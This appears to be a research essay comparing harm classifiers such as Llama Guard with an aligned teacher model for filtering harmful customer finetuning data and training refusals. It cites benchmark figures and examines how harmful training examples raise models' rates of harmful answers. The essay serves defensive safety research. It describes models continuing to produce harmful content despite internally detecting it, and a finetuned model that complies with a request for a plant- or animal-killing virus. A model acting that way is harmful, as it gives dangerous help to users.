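The adapted Llama Guard filter removed nearly all of the damage. Its 0.6-point difference from Ref-Teacher is six answers in a thousand, which could be chance in a single test of that size. On this evidence, a classifier can replace the teacher for detection if the trainer has labelled data like the customer's.

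Adapting the classifier probably made a large difference. Llama Guard 3 has an F1 score of 64.1 on BeaverTails prompts. If its precision there is 95%, as it was on BeaverTails responses, it catches about 48% of the harmful prompts. In a file of 500 harmful and 500 harmless examples, that filter would leave about 260 harmful ones, roughly a third of the remaining data. Ordinary finetuning on data that was 30% harmful led to 57.3% harmful answers. A real customer's harmful examples will also differ from those used to adapt the classifier, so results in practice may fall anywhere between those of the adapted and unadapted classifiers.

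The test also favours both filters because the harmful training examples and the test prompts all come from BeaverTails, and the judge is a classifier from the same project. The training and test prompts don't overlap, but they share a style and a set of harm categories.

### What starting from a base model adds

Ham and colleagues argue that safety-aligned weights are a poor starting point for a customer's task. Their evidence is the percentage of GSM8K problems solved after finetuning. The last row in this table comes from the 2025 version of the paper:

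| Training | Clean data | 10% harmful | 50% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 safety examples, then customer data | 41.1 | 39.9 | 37.1 |
| 1,000 safety examples, then customer data | 42.8 | 43.4 | 42.7 |
| Base model, 1,000 safety examples and customer data together | 47.6 | 47.9 | 45.0 |
| Base model with Ref-Teacher | 48.8 | 49.0 | 44.8 |

Most of the accuracy gain appears before the teacher is used. With 10% harmful data and 1,000 safety examples, switching to base weights adds 4.5 points and the teacher adds another 1.1. With 50% harmful data, the teacher adds nothing. The paper's ablation of the filter and the distillation also shows that neither is the main source of the gain.

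In the third row, the safety examples are also mixed with the customer's data instead of coming first, so it differs from the second row in two ways. Mixing alone doesn't seem to explain the gain. Ham and colleagues ran SafeInstruct, one of the baselines, which adds safety examples to the customer's data, in the usual way on an aligned model. With 10% harmful data, the resulting model solved 42.2% of the problems, close to the second row's result.

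So the accuracy gain is a reason to start from base weights, and a trainer who used a classifier instead of the teacher would presumably get it too.

### The missing experiment

The obvious next test is to finetune a base model on refusals and customer data filtered by Llama Guard. Ham and colleagues used Llama Guard as a filter only when they started from safety-aligned weights. When they started from base weights, they filtered with the teacher or not at all.

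Their results still allow a rough forecast. They trained the base model with 1,000 safety examples and several shares of harmful customer data. A filter applied to half-harmful data would reduce the harmful share, so each of those runs can stand in for a filter of a certain quality:

| Harmful examples the filter catches | Harmful share of what is left | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 15.7 |
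| 57% | 30% | 4.3 |
| 89% | 10% | 2.0 |
| All | 0% | 0.9 |

The 15.7% in the first row and the 7.3% given earlier come from separate sets of runs, which may have used different amounts of safety data. The forecast assumes that the filter never flags harmless examples and that the share of harmful examples matters more than the number of examples.

By this estimate, a classifier that caught 90% of harmful examples would bring the base model's rate of harmful answers to about 2%, and a perfect classifier would match Ref-Teacher's 0.9%, both without distillation. Even Llama Guard 3 as released, with an estimated recall of 48%, might bring the rate down to about 5%. The refusals in the training data seem to offset much of the effect of the harmful examples that a weak filter misses.

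One experiment in the 2025 version comes closer to full replacement by using Llama Guard 3 itself as the teacher for the base version of Llama 3 8B, with 10% harmful data. Llama Guard's activations supplied the refusal feature, and the base model learned to match Llama Guard's token probabilities on the safety data. The finished model solved 49.5% of the mathematics problems, about the same as with the purpose-trained teacher, but gave harmful answers 7.4% of the time, compared with 0.5% with that teacher.

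Ham and colleagues attribute the weaker results of ready-made models in this role to less accurate classification. The distillation may also contribute. Llama Guard has learned to output verdicts, not to answer users safely, so its probabilities for the words of a refusal are unlikely to be a good target to copy. A trainer would do better to take only the labels from Llama Guard and get the refusals elsewhere.

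### The case for substitution

Base models may need less refusal training than expected. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) cites evidence that they refuse some harmful instructions, and that a refusal direction taken from an instruction-tuned model also works in its base version. *SafeEvo* (2026) found that models with only pretraining refused 15% to 48% of harmful queries. These findings conflict with the 2024 paper on the refusal direction, which states that base models do not refuse harmful requests.

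*SafeEvo* also isolated a small set of connected parts in each model, containing under 1% of its parameters, that refused every harmful query in a new test when run alone. Disabling those parts made the models considerably more harmful. The perfect refusal rate shows that refusal behaviour exists before safety training, but it doesn't by itself show that the parts can distinguish harmful queries from harmless ones.

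This makes the exploration problem in reinforcement learning less severe for such models than for one that never refuses. If a base model had a 15% chance of refusing each harmful prompt, a group of eight answers would include at least one refusal 73% of the time. But the measured rates are averages over many prompts, and a model that always refuses some prompts and never refuses the rest would still get no signal on the rest.

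AlphaAlign-Zero is the best evidence that labels can mostly replace a safety-aligned model. Zhang and colleagues report that their method needs fewer than 200 training steps and only a harmful or harmless label for each prompt, which a classifier could supply. In one of their examples, a story about a dying world contains a request for a virus that kills plants or animals. The trained base model was given no safety explanations to imitate, but it explains that creating such a virus would be highly dangerous and unethical, then declines. Qwen's own finetuned version starts to comply.

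Plain refusals are also easy to obtain. Bianchi and colleagues published a ready-made set, and a few hundred to a thousand examples were enough in their experiments. A refusal to explain bomb-making can be a single sentence, and the same sentence would work for most other dangerous requests. If plain refusals are all the trainer wants, the difficult part is deciding which prompts should get them, which is what a classifier does.

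### The case against

A classifier's label indicates when the model should refuse, but it doesn't supply the wording of the refusal. Every method that worked here got that wording from another source. Ham and colleagues needed thousands of written refusals, and AlphaAlign-Zero's prompt template included one.

*Safety Pretraining* (2025) divides the work in the same way at a much larger scale. Its researchers scored web pages for harm and turned those with the two highest scores into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request. The score determined which pages to use, while the assistant's replies followed separate guidelines, such as acknowledging the request without judging the person and briefly explaining why the request was harmful.

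Even a method that works directly on a model's activations needs refusal text. HARC trains a model so that its harmfulness and refusal signals rise together on harmful inputs. For a harmful prompt, part of its loss is

max(0, m − p(harm)) + max(0, m − p(refuse))

where p(harm) and p(refuse) are the cosine similarities of the activations to the two directions, and m is the level that both should reach. The loss is zero only if both do. The full method applies the same idea to responses and adds a KL penalty on harmless prompts, and it cut the average success rate of four jailbreaks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to less than a quarter of what it had been. Yet Chua and colleagues still included an ordinary cross-entropy loss with refusals such as "I'm sorry" as the target.

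The analysis also shows why detection isn't enough. The model's activations indicated harmful content while the model was generating it, but the model kept going. Even a perfect classifier inside the model would not have helped unless training had connected its output to a refusal.

The wording of a refusal matters most where a one-line apology is a bad answer, as with questions about self-harm. A classifier may give an empathetic refusal and a curt one the same label. An aligned model can provide an example of the better response, and its probabilities also indicate acceptable alternatives at each token. Ham and colleagues' main measures, harmful answers and task accuracy, don't make clear how much this helps, because neither captures the quality of a refusal or the rate of over-refusal.

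A pipeline that replaces the aligned model with a classifier can still depend on an aligned model at an earlier stage. GPT-3.5-turbo, a safety-aligned model, wrote the refusals that Bianchi and colleagues published, and Qwen3Guard was built from aligned models. Avoiding aligned models entirely would require a classifier trained on human labels, like the original Llama Guard, and refusals written by people. That seems feasible for a thousand examples, but none of these studies tried it.

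A practical objection is that good aligned models are free to download. Ham and colleagues made the safety-aligned weights that did so badly in their comparison by training a base model on up to 10,000 examples. According to the 2025 version, Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 60.7% of the GSM8K problems before finetuning and 65.8% after finetuning with itself as the teacher, while the base model reached only 49.0% with Ref-Teacher. The Instruct model was less safe on BeaverTails prompts, with 13.9% harmful answers after finetuning, so a provider would still have to add refusals and a better filter. But a provider that gave up the Instruct model to start from base weights would lose far more mathematical ability than that switch gained in the experiment.
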